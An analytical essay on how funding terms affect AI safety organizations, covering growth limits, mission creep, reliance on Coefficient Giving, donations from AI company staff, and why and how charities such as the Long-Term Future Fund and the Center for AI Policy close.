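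NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $108 million of the grant is base funding and the other $52 million depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Holding back part of the money until Resolution can use it makes sense, but a hiring target can create the same pressure to spend as an expiring budget. If Resolution needs two more researchers to unlock a payment, it may be tempted to hire candidates it would otherwise turn down. Coefficient Giving could avoid this by paying when Resolution has found people it wants to hire, with no penalty for finding them late.

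Public accounts of organizations growing too fast are hard to find. This is weak evidence that it rarely happens, because organizations usually write about their growth when they are recruiting or raising money. Kairos, for example, published its plans alongside advertisements for ten jobs.

Growth is also harder when many organizations attempt it at once. BlueDot's *Startup studio*, written when BlueDot had five staff, estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety. Kairos thinks the field is now shortest of generalists who can run projects and organizations, and that this shortage limits how much money the field can absorb. FAR.AI, another research organization, also secured over $30 million in 2025 to expand, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If one organization expands by hiring an experienced manager from another, its capacity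 grows but the field's may not. A funder that supports both may pay a higher salary each time the same person changes jobs.

### Can computing and AI agents replace staff?

An organization can increase its computing tenfold in an afternoon, and AI agents, unlike new employees, don't need interviews or visas. If the agents turn out to be a poor use of money, the organization can stop paying for them the next month without laying anyone off. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and Resolution expects to need still more "compute and/or humans" later, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

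Automation can relieve a small team, as it did at Kairos. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, while the number of strong applicants grew more slowly. Kairos had to automate much more of its screening and other operations, because otherwise its staff would have spent much of their time rejecting people.

With AI agents, research may be limited by how fast results can be checked rather than how fast they can be produced. Suppose ten researchers can each check four results a week. Once their agents produce 40 results a week, more computing helps only if checking gets faster or the researchers can pick the 40 most promising results from a larger number. Agents can help with checking too, but in safety research someone still has to decide when to trust an agent's checks, and that may be the question being studied.

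Agents will therefore probably do most to increase the amount of money an organization can use well where their work is easy to check. Software can verify a formal proof, for example, and a standard benchmark can run on each new model with little supervision. Epoch's benchmarking and part of Resolution's theoretical work should therefore benefit more than work that is harder to check. Even when a proof is correct, though, a researcher has to judge whether the theorem captures anything important about safety.

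Spending on computing can also hide the fact that an organization has too much money. A group that has run out of good experiments can run mediocre ones and look busy, whereas a group that can't find good people to hire ends the year with a large bank balance, which the funder will notice.

### Signs a funder could watch

To judge whether an organization is growing too fast, a funder should ask whether last year's hires now work without much help and whether some have begun to train others. If those hires still take as much of the founders' time as they did in their first month, the next round of hiring should wait. Headcount and total output are poor measures of whether growth is too fast. In the model, an organization that hires 20 people has the same first-year output as one that hires nobody, although it produces three times as much in the second year.

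The director could also ask each manager, six months after a hire, whether they would hire the same person again. A falling share of yeses, or a rise in the number of people who leave within their first year, would suggest that standards are slipping. Managers will be more honest if the individual answers stay inside the organization and the funder sees only the trend.

Delays can be a sign of too few senior staff. If finished papers wait two months for the research director's comments, hiring five more researchers will mostly lengthen the queue. Grant applications at BlueDot or experiment results from AI agents can also pile up waiting for senior review.

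The most useful question a funder can ask about money is what the organization would cut if its grant were 20% smaller. If the director names a specific researcher or a promising experiment, the organization can probably use the full amount well. If the director names a second retreat, or "additional computing" with no experiment attached, the organization may already have as much as it can use well. The question works only if an honest answer doesn't automatically reduce the grant. Otherwise, directors will learn to name a researcher regardless of what they would actually cut.

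A missed hiring target is often a good sign. An organization that planned to hire ten people, found six it wanted and kept the rest of the money has shown that it can turn down candidates even when it has the money to hire them.

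## Do grant terms pull organizations away from their mission?

An organization with more money than its existing work can use may start new kinds of work. A training program might set up a research team, or a research group might open a policy office. This could be an excellent decision, or it could be mission creep, in which funding or the need to survive draws an organization away from its purpose.

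### A test for mission creep

An evaluator can tell mission creep from a good change of plan by asking whether the organization would have made the change with unrestricted money. For example, a research group that uses a restricted grant to open a policy office might have opened one anyway, in which case the grant only paid for its plan. If the group would have run more experiments instead, the grant's terms changed the plan.

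Suppose a funder offers an alignment research group $300,000 for policy work, which the group thinks would do 40% as much good per dollar as its experiments. With unrestricted money it would run experiments. But it can't have this money for experiments, so it compares the policy work with nothing, just as the director with $200,000 left compared the equipment with nothing. Even if managing the work costs senior staff time worth $60,000 of research, the group gains by its own reckoning:

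300,000 × 0.4 − 60,000 = $60,000.

It will accept, and it will accept the next such offer too.

The case is harder to judge if the funder also gives a reason. A program officer might explain that a legislature is about to vote on testing rules and that nobody else with the group's expertise is free to advise legislators. If this persuades the group that policy work now matters more than its next experiment, the group would do that work with unrestricted money too. That is a good change of plan, even though the funder asked for it. A funder that wants to know whether its reason or the grant's terms changed the group's plan can make its case, offer the same sum as general support, and see what the group does.

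Mission creep can still do good. If the group is wrong about policy work and the funder is right, the restricted grant will achieve more than the experiments would have. The test identifies changes the organization wouldn't have chosen, but someone still has to judge whether its own choice would have been better.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether an organization would have chosen the same work with unrestricted money. According to Manifund, BlueDot Impact had made only 27 grants before 2026, worth $12,012 in total. It then began making grants at scale, and in September 2026 it took over Coefficient Giving's career grant program, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot would probably have made some grants anyway, since paying people to change careers is a natural next step for a training organization, and it already had general support that it could have spent on courses. The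 Coefficient program is harder to judge, because BlueDot might have preferred to spend that money on more courses.

Any change an organization makes with general support passes the test automatically. A better question in that case is whether its leaders would have closed an existing program to pay for the new one. If not, they may be adding it only because the money is there.

### When a restriction changes what an organization does

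Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence, the standard theory of how funders influence organizations, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). An organization has to satisfy whoever controls the resources it needs. It depends more on a provider if the resource is important, if the provider can decide who gets it and how they use it, and if there are few other providers. A funder that gives general support lets the organization decide how to use the money, but still decides who gets the next grant.

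A restriction changes an organization's work only if the grant is larger than what the organization would have spent on that purpose had the money been unrestricted. Suppose a group has $3 million of general support and wants to spend 10% of its total budget on policy. If a funder adds $300,000 for policy, the group wants to spend $330,000 of its $3.3 million on policy, so it adds $30,000 to the grant and the restriction has no effect. If the funder instead adds $1 million for policy, the group wants to spend $400,000 on policy but has to spend $1 million, so the restriction shifts $600,000 from other work to policy.

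Grant terms can pull small organizations with little general support much further from their mission. If the group had only $300,000 of general support, the $300,000 policy grant would make policy half of its work instead of a tenth.

A restriction can also hold an organization to its stated purpose. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and promotes AI safeguards, on condition that it doesn't use the money to influence elections. According to *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, many people had expected the first $20 million to pay for political advertisements. The restriction kept that money on education and policy. If the group could move other money from education to elections, though, the restriction would have had less effect on its total election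 spending.

Depending on a funder doesn't always make an organization timid. In *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (2004), Mark Chaves, Laura Stephens and Joseph Galaskiewicz studied religious congregations across the United States and charities in Minneapolis and St. Paul. They found that government funding either made no difference to political activity or was associated with more of it. But foundation grantees may have more reason to be cautious, because a foundation can usually drop a grantee without justifying the decision.

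### The Ford Foundation's BUILD grants

The most complete evidence on flexible funding comes from BUILD, a $1 billion Ford Foundation program for social justice organizations. Each grantee received five years of general support, plus money to strengthen its management, finances and staff. The median grantee got 18% of its annual budget from BUILD. Over five years, that adds up to 90% of one year's budget, slightly more than MacKenzie Scott's median gift.

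*Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) covers 289 organizations whose first grants began between 2016 and 2019. It draws on 110 survey responses, interviews with 27 organizations and four focus groups. In the survey, 83% of grantees said BUILD had contributed "to a large extent" to their ability to achieve their mission, and 78% said the same about their strategy.

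Seventy percent of grantees said BUILD had helped them consolidate or deepen existing work, which is evidence that flexible money doesn't usually lead organizations to scatter their efforts. In 20 of the 27 interviews, grantees said BUILD had supported efforts that no other funder would. One had spent the money on testing and revising an experimental program, which it said a project grant wouldn't have allowed. This suggests that restricted grants had kept some organizations from work they considered important.

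Some grantees did enter new fields. Fundar, a Mexican group that promotes democracy and public participation, used BUILD money to support the parents of the 43 students from the Ayotzinapa teachers' college who disappeared in 2014. Fundar had never done this kind of work, and it told the evaluators that organizations without such support might not have been able to take the risk. It believes the work served its mission. A skeptic could reply that almost any work with victims of state violence fits a mission as broad as promoting democracy, so it helps to ask what an organization would have given up to do it.

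The survey also found signs of overexpansion. In 2024, 30% of grantees said that growth funded by BUILD couldn't last beyond the grant, up from 16% in 2021. This could be because leaders added programs too freely, or because they expanded a good existing program and then lost the grant.

Grantees with flexible terms were still under pressure to please Ford. In a survey, 19% of grantees said they had become more financially dependent on the foundation, and 38% said uncertainty about its future funding had disrupted their planning. Ford's program officers hadn't clearly documented why some organizations received a second grant, and teams seemed to use different criteria, so grantees that wanted another five years of support had to guess what their program officers were looking for.

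This is weak evidence about cause and effect. Ford commissioned the evaluation, which had no control group, and grantees mostly judged their own success. The 83% represents about 91 organizations, or fewer than a third of the 289. Organizations that received more money from Ford were no more likely to reply than those that received less, which is reassuring. But the survey's list of drawbacks covered only finances, so it can't show how often organizations drifted from their missions. Three-quarters of grantees made strategy a primary focus of their grant, and an organization that receives general support without that focus may be less disciplined.

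The Ford Foundation itself was convinced of the value of general support, which grew from a third of its grantmaking budget in 2015 to 80% in 2022, according to its *What we've built with BUILD*. Ford has since ended BUILD, but Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn't* reports that the foundation plans to offer flexible support in most of its grantmaking.

### How much of the money comes from one funder?

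A common estimate in early 2025 was that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. That is probably still true. The table uses Manifund's figures for 2025 and expected giving in 2026.

| | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| All other listed funders | $157M | $852M |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

Other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If they also supplied a fifth of its AI safety money, Good Ventures' share that year was about 58%. For 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient staff, puts AI grants from Good Ventures alone at around $1 billion. Dustin Moskovitz is also giving $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing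 Fund's main round and about $5 million through Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grantmaking. That brings the share from his and Cari Tuna's fortune to about 56%.

Coefficient's 2026 share also depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published a list of its AI safety grants. Without the money Manifund expects from the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

An organization that Coefficient turns down should have more alternatives than before, because giving by other funders is set to grow more than fivefold. But many of those funders find their own grantees. The funders that accept general applications expect to give only about $142 million in 2026, and some of that money also comes from Moskovitz.

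In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from or declined to fund several kinds of work, including research on the moral status of AI systems, some right-of-center policy groups, and organizations close to the rationalist community, such as the one that runs the forum LessWrong. Good Ventures said its leaders had limited time and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. The areas it left made up less than 5% of its annual giving, but an organization in one of them could lose most of its budget. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

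Some of these decisions didn't last. By October 2025, Good Ventures was open to funding work on the moral status of AI and more right-of-center AI policy. In 2026, Moskovitz contributed to Lightcone Commons, which the head of LessWrong's parent organization had launched. An organization that dropped one of these subjects in 2024 to stay in favor might have been able to get funding for it again within two years.

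### Do grantees plan to please their funder?

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* gives a first-hand account of strategy meetings in which organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea, and argues that one program officer's decision can almost determine whether a grantee survives. An organization can sensibly ask whether anyone will pay for a plan, but abandoning the plan it still thinks is best to get funding is mission creep. Outsiders rarely see this because the abandoned plan never appears in a proposal.

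A funder's advice can also improve a grantee's plans. A program officer who reads dozens of proposals may know that three other groups are about to run the same experiment, or that a cautious team could handle a much larger project. Coefficient Giving is proud of encouraging grantees such as Redwood Research and Epoch AI to propose bigger plans.

But even a funder with better judgment than its grantees can leave the field worse off if they all follow it. Suppose ten organizations each choose between two research directions, only one of which will work. Each has a 60% chance of choosing correctly by itself, and the funder has a 70% chance. If everyone follows the funder, seven organizations are right on average instead of six, but there is a 30% chance that all ten are wrong. If they choose separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is

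0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. Real research groups read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so the true difference is smaller. Still, when one success can benefit everyone, a funder should be slow to steer all its grantees the same way.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's strategy. He also wants his staff to take responsibility for whole problems and help create organizations they think are missing. Those aims conflict when the program officer, who controls the money, disagrees with a founder about what the new organization should do.

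Coefficient Giving acknowledges its blind spots and encourages other funders to make different bets. Many of its top grantees want less than half of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about another dollar from Good Ventures. This limit reduces their dependence on Good Ventures but gives the other donors more power. If a grantee caps Good Ventures at half of its budget, losing $1 million from another donor can cost it $2 million in total.

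### Donations from AI company staff

Many of those other donors may soon be people who work at AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Giving 1% of that to AI safety each year would provide $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Little of the employees' money is likely to arrive right away, because many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

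Critics expect donations from Anthropic employees to favor technical research and evaluations over groups that want to stop or restrict AI development. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that little will reach PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would lose money if such groups succeeded, and people who chose to work at an AI company are likely to believe in its approach to safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a bitter split between the company and the safety movement, which could make staff even less willing to support the company's critics.

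The donors don't need to coordinate for this to happen. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees will donate in similar directions because they share sources of information, friends, advisers and a financial interest. It also acknowledges the main objections, which are that the thousands of employees have varied views, some criticize the company internally, drug company employees donate to critics of their industry, and government funding for AI safety is growing.

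Some large funders are independent of AI company staff. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund. Jaan Tallinn is giving $34 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and his priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so a financial interest in an AI company doesn't always stop a donor from supporting efforts to restrict AI.

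People disagree about how independent Coefficient Giving is. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient, reports that the head of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of rejecting her organization to serve Anthropic's interests. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger, the CEO, said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." By default, Coefficient now gives its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in how policy affects those companies.

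Unrestricted terms address only part of the critics' concern. If a donor pays for three years of general support upfront, the organization can criticize the donor's employer without risking that money. But the terms don't affect which organizations the donor chooses, so the field's mix of work can shift without any organization changing its mission. Suppose existing funders give $1.85 billion a year, 5% of it to groups that want to stop or restrict AI development, and AI company staff add $1 billion, 2% of it to those groups. The groups' income rises by about a fifth, from $93 million to $113 million, but their share of the total falls from 5% to 4%. The smaller share is a loss if they are competing with the rest of the field for attention, but not if they simply need enough money to do their work.

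The conflict of interest is sharpest for organizations that evaluate AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has said that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter and has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from AI company employees.

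## Why do so few organizations choose to close, and can a grant change that?

An organization that can't fund its work can change the work to suit donors or close. Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to move into AI safety, chose to close in 2025. According to *Arkose is closing*, Arkose had applied to all the major funders of such work and had little money left, and it preferred to close rather than drastically change its work to appeal to them.

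Closing is harder to choose when an organization still has plenty of money, because its staff could carry on for another year or two. Charities in that position seem to close rarely, and the terms of their grants are part of the reason.

### How often do charities close by choice?

Nobody seems to have counted how many organizations choose to close. *How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (Lu, Shon and Zhang, 2019) cites an estimate that 2.14% of US charities disappeared each year between 1989 and 2000, which would add up to about a fifth in ten years. In the paper's own sample of 272,729 charities from 2005 to 2015, only 3.5% dissolved. Part of the gap probably arises because the paper counts a charity as dissolved only if it failed to file a tax return for three years in a row and permanently lost its tax exemption. A charity that closes properly files a final return and has no later ones to miss, so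 this method may overlook the most orderly closures.

Hernandez Ortiz (2022), in *Organizational Discontinuity in Nonprofit Organizations*, traced 398 charities that were active in 2003, most of which seemed to have vanished by 2019. Of these, 68 had merged into another organization and 167 had closed, including 96 that filed the legal papers and 71 that just stopped. Filing the papers doesn't show that a charity closed by choice, since one that has run out of money may file them too.

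The best evidence that charities put off closing is testimony. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *For Some Charities, Shutting Down Helps Protect Their Legacies*, the head of GuideStar, which collects information on charities, described organizations that "muddle through" while becoming less effective. Experts in the Chronicle's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* (2025) said that charities usually try to survive at all costs, look for a merger if that fails, and often don't plan for closing. Some of these experts advise charities on closing for a living, so they may see more need for it than others would.

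### Who gets the leftover money?

Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz (2005) argue that some features of nonprofits that earlier research had ignored may affect how they close. One obvious feature is that nonprofits have no owners. When a company closes, its owners keep whatever is left after it pays its debts, so they have a reason to close a business that is wasting money, but nobody in a charity has that reason.

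US law requires a closing charity to pay its debts and pass what remains to other nonprofits, as Hernandez Ortiz explains, or to a government for public use. The charity can pay its staff what it owes them, including reasonable severance, but the staff can't divide the rest among themselves. Its final tax return must give the value and recipient of each asset, according to MinistryWatch. The charity must also say on the return whether any director, officer or key employee will help run the organization receiving the assets or have a financial interest in it (Griesmann, 2009). It can answer yes, but it has to name the person and explain.

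Grant terms also affect where leftover money goes when an organization closes. Unspent money from a restricted grant usually goes back to the funder, while the board can normally choose which charity receives leftover general support. Either way, the staff lose their jobs and the leaders lose the organization they built their reputations on.

### Closing with $2 million in the bank

Suppose an organization has $2 million left, and its program produces 30 cents of value per dollar. The funder's next option produces a dollar of value per dollar. If the organization continues until the money runs out, it produces

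$2 million × 0.3 = $0.6 million of value.

If the organization closes now, it might spend $0.5 million on severance and existing obligations, such as the rest of an office lease. The other $1.5 million would go back to the funder and produce $1.5 million of value.

Closing would be the right choice here even if it cost $1.3 million. But closing costs can justify carrying on for a while. If the program produced 80 cents of value per dollar, spending the whole $2 million would produce $1.6 million, slightly more than closing would. In that case, the funder should let the organization finish the grant and not renew it.

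The staff may see the choice differently. Suppose they give value created elsewhere half the weight of value created by their own program, and losing their jobs early is as bad for them as a $0.4 million drop in the program's value. Severance makes up $0.3 million of the $0.5 million in closing costs, and they value it in full.

| | Value produced | Worth to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0.6M | $0.6M |
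| Close with severance | $1.5M | 0.75 + 0.3 − 0.4 = $0.65M |
| Close without severance | $1.8M | 0.9 − 0.4 = $0.5M |

The funder would most like the organization to close without severance, but without severance the staff would rather continue, and the funder would get only $0.6 million of value. Paying $0.3 million in severance makes the staff prefer closing and raises the value to the funder to $1.5 million.

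The funder has to promise the severance in advance. Without that promise, once the staff admit that their program isn't worth its cost, the funder can save $0.3 million by refusing to pay. Staff who expect this will say nothing and keep working.

Promises about leftover money are also easy to change if they aren't written into a grant. Effective Ventures UK, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, bought Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, with £17 million from Open Philanthropy and later decided to sell it. *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* at first said that the proceeds would go to high-impact charities. An update on May 3 said that Effective Ventures would spend some of them on its own general costs, because it was itself a high-impact charity. That may have been a good use of the money, but it was also the most convenient one for the people deciding.

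### Waiting for a rescue

An organization has even less reason to close if it expects someone to rescue it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. He observed that socialist governments kept rescuing state-owned firms that lost money, and that managers who counted on a rescue paid less attention to costs.

A funder can create the same problem through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose it supports 20 organizations, and two run out of money each year. Rescuing one costs $300,000 and saves work worth $400,000, so each rescue looks worthwhile. But if the organizations come to expect rescues, they may plan less carefully, so that six run out of money each year instead of two. Rescuing all six costs $1.8 million. If the funder had refused rescues from the start, only two would have failed, and $800,000 worth of work would have been lost.

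AI safety funders have let several organizations fail. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, appealed publicly for donations in 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would shut down unless it found more money within 30 days. It didn't, and Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that CAIP was closing after two years for lack of funding. A commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* also blamed that organization's closure entirely on lack of money. Rescues are harder to find because a funder that gives a weak grantee another six months of funding has little reason to announce it.

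A funder that refuses to rescue organizations can still help them close well by paying for severance and the handover of unfinished work. This money doesn't keep an organization going, so managers have much less reason to be careless than if they expected a rescue.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and new projects, in recent years mostly in AI safety. In August 2026 it announced that it would close with about $3.7 million left. According to Manifund, the LTFF gave $1.2 million in 2025, so at that pace the remaining money would have lasted about three more years.

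The fund's outgoing head explained the decision to close in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but several funders now have large programs for similar applicants. The managers had also found other work that seemed more valuable to them. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, the joint grantmaking platform.

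The head of the fund also thought the field needed people who could spot important ideas that others had missed, and doubted that its main shortage was time to evaluate applications. In the head's view, full-time grantmakers spend too little time on research or running organizations to become good at spotting such ideas.

The last reason was legal. The fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and many of its most promising grants created legal risks for CEA, for example because they went to individuals, companies or work close to policy. The fund's head had increasingly taken CEA's limits into account when choosing which grants to consider.

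The managers closed the fund instead of handing it to a new team because they thought donors had trusted them personally. EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund with a new team, which will have to earn its own reputation. About $0.9 million of the old fund's balance went to the new fund as a seed grant. The managers kept control of the other $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects meant to improve the long-term future.

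They wanted to finish without significantly lowering the standard a project must meet to get a grant. That would have been hard if they funded only their own applicants, because they had to give away more than twice their 2025 total in a few months. So they put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which expected to grant around $45 million and had far more projects to choose from.

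The drawback is that funders in this round split the cost of projects they all like. The LTFF supplied less than 5% of the money, so some of its contribution probably saved other funders money on projects they would have supported anyway. Outsiders cannot yet check whether the funding standard was maintained, because Lightcone Commons had published no results by November 1. The seed grant also gave a quarter of the decision to a team with no track record.

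Habryka was a manager of the closing fund and had founded the platform that received most of its money. Lightcone Commons waived its 5% fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, which cost it about $100,000. A commenter on the announcement welcomed this but pointed out that the larger risk was bias, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving the money. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but publishing who recommended each grant would make any bias easier to judge.

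Closing was easier for the LTFF than it would be for most organizations. The fund had relied largely on managers who spent most of their time on other work, so few people's livelihoods depended on it.

### Which closures were voluntary?

Longview Philanthropy also chose to close its public Emerging Challenges Fund in 2026. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022, far less than the $60 million Longview gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. Longview wrote in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running the fund well took sustained attention and that its own strength was advising major donors.

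These two decisions made sense separately but left some donors without a recommended fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that its fund for catastrophic risks had relied on only the two funds affected. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a nuclear weapons fund, was ready for evaluation in 2026. Much of the money donated from October on will therefore be held until 2027.

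Evidence Action, a charity that runs health and poverty programs, ended its No Lean Season program in 2019. The program lent farm workers in Bangladesh about $20 each to travel for work in the hungry months before harvest. Earlier, smaller trials had gone well, but a randomized trial of the program at scale in 2017, with more than 40,000 loans, found that it hadn't increased migration. Evidence Action stopped raising money for it in 2018.

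In early 2019, Evidence Action heard allegations of a forged government approval and a request for a bribe, and it dropped the local partner that ran No Lean Season. It then decided to close the program because finding a new partner would cost too much, given the trial results. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which had once listed No Lean Season among its top charities, agreed with the decision in *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*. GiveWell didn't think the program was bad, but thought it was unlikely to be one of the best uses of more money.

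Evidence Action made the decision itself, but it was already under pressure. The Global Innovation Fund's *No Lean Season* records that the fund suspended its support after learning of a fatal accident involving migrants and then of the alleged financial impropriety.

GiveWell planned to move the closed program's leftover money to Evidence Action's deworming program and recommend cutting that program's next grant by the same amount. If $1 million remained, a planned $5 million grant would become $4 million. This in effect returned the money to the funder. Evidence Action therefore gained nothing financially from the closure, but it kept GiveWell's good opinion, which probably mattered more.

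The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that helped found the study of AI safety, had no choice about closing. According to the institute's own account, the Oxford faculty it belonged to stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed it in April 2024. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes a statement in which Oxford also described the closure as the university's decision.

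| What closed | Type | What decided it | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Fund | Its managers' choice | Yes |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Fund | Longview's choice | Yes |
| No Lean Season | Program | Evidence Action's choice, under pressure | Mostly |
| Arkose | Organization | Lack of funding, and refusal to change its work | Partly |
| Wytham Abbey | Venue | Its parent's board, after it missed its funders' bar | No |
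| Future of Humanity Institute | University institute | Oxford's decision | No |
| Center for AI Policy | Organization | Lack of funding | No |
| AI Safety Support | Organization | Lack of funding, according to a commenter | No |

None of the independent AI safety organizations closed while it still had plenty of money. All the clearly voluntary closures were of funds or programs within organizations that carried on. In *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives*, Giving What We Can describes a similar decision to end or hand over ten of its own initiatives, from translations to a donor lottery. Effective Ventures UK did plan to close, but by turning its projects into independent organizations, according to Civil Society's *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale*.

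An organization can end a program more easily if it can move the staff and money to another one, as general support allows. If the grant is restricted to one program, the organization has to give up the money when it admits that the program isn't working.

### Exit grants and closing reserves

Exit grants can pay for an orderly wind-down, but they are usually expensive. Coefficient Giving's animal welfare team often gives one more year of funding at the same level. If the organization in the example spends $2 million a year, a $2 million exit grant would produce $0.6 million of value. Three months' budget, or $0.5 million, would cover the same severance and lease. A full year makes more sense if another funder might take over or if people depend on the organization's services.

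Exit grants may also reward waiting. If a funder gives them only to organizations it drops, an organization that volunteers to close gets less than one that applies for renewal and is turned down. A funder should offer at least as much to organizations that volunteer.

Exit grants funded the closure of the Full Frame Initiative, a US charity that helped public agencies improve people's well-being. In the summer of 2024, it had $1.6 million and plenty of demand for its work, but donations were falling and one of its three executives had left. That October, its board voted to close. Its major donors then gave just over $1 million for the wind-down, including $800,000 from one family.

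Full Frame kept all 11 staff until late spring 2025 and paid them severance. It also put its research online and gave small stipends to 19 former collaborators, who agreed to keep promoting its approach. The ending was graceful but expensive, as the extra grants alone came to a third of the charity's annual budget. The Chronicle of Philanthropy doesn't estimate how much good those grants did, and most of the people praising the closure arranged or paid for it.

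An organization can also save for its own closing. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Leading at the End*, John MacIntosh, who advises charities in difficulty, recommends three to six months of operating money for a really good closure. CAIP had about one month. The article describes a group that nearly met its fundraising goal but closed after 22 years, while it could still afford severance and a last round of programs.

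A struggling organization will be tempted to spend its closing reserve on staying open. A grant could prevent this by restricting part of the money to closing costs and releasing it for general use if the organization is healthy when the grant ends.

Reserves also leave money idle. If 20 grantees each held $0.5 million, they would tie up $10 million. A funder could instead promise to cover closing costs and set aside $2 million, enough for four closures at once. This would tie up much less money, but the promise would be worthless if the funder itself failed, as the FTX Future Fund did.

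### End dates and advice on leftover money

Focused research organizations set an end date when they start, so they don't have to decide later whether to close. They are nonprofits with a full-time team that builds one tool or dataset, usually over about five years, and then stops or hands it on. Closing on schedule isn't a failure, so it does less harm to reputations. The first ones date from around 2021, so there is little evidence yet on whether they do stop. An end date also turns the remaining money into an expiring budget, and the best staff may leave early to take other jobs.

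Oxford set up the Future of Humanity Institute for an initial three years, and it lasted 19. The extensions were clearly worthwhile, since in the institute's ninth year its founder, Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence*, which brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. A fixed lifetime works much better for a benchmark or dataset, where people can agree on when the work is finished, than for open-ended research.

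A funder can also let the closing team advise on how to spend the money it gives up, as the LTFF's managers did. Suppose the staff in the example can recommend how to spend $0.5 million of the money they return, and therefore value what that money achieves almost as much as their own work, with a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Closing is then worth $0.2 million more to them, enough for them to choose it even without severance. If their recommendations are only 80% as good as the funder's own choices, the funder loses $0.1 million. The funder should still make the final decision, because otherwise the team could send the money to its own next employer.

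### Would easier closing end good research too soon?

The main objection to severance is that it might tempt a team to give up too early, since research often looks unsuccessful for years before it produces results. In the example, staff with severance close if their program would produce less than 32.5 cents per dollar, compared with 25 cents without it. But closing is the better use of the money whenever the program would produce less than 75 cents, so even with severance the staff keep the program open too long. Severance that replaces only part of what people lose is unlikely to make them quit work they believe in.

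Teams can still misjudge their own chances. Suppose a research group with $2 million left has a 30% chance of a result worth $5 million and will otherwise produce only $0.2 million of value. Its expected value is

0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = $1.64 million,

slightly more than the $1.5 million from closing. It should continue, even though it will probably fail. A discouraged team that put its chance at 20% would calculate $1.16 million and close. Before closing, a group should therefore ask a few researchers outside it how likely they think success is.

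The greater danger is that exit grants make it easier for funders to end support too early. A program officer who can offer a year's money and a kind letter may drop a slow project sooner than one who has to picture the staff out of work. Howard Hughes investigators, whose funder was willing to wait, took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers. Dropping a project by mistake is also hard to undo, because people who stop getting paid find other jobs, as the commenter on AI Safety Support's closure pointed out.

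An organization can end a project and still learn whether it worked. When Evidence Action closed No Lean Season, a second large trial of the program was still collecting data. Evidence Action planned to finish the trial so that anyone who wanted to try the idea again would have the results.

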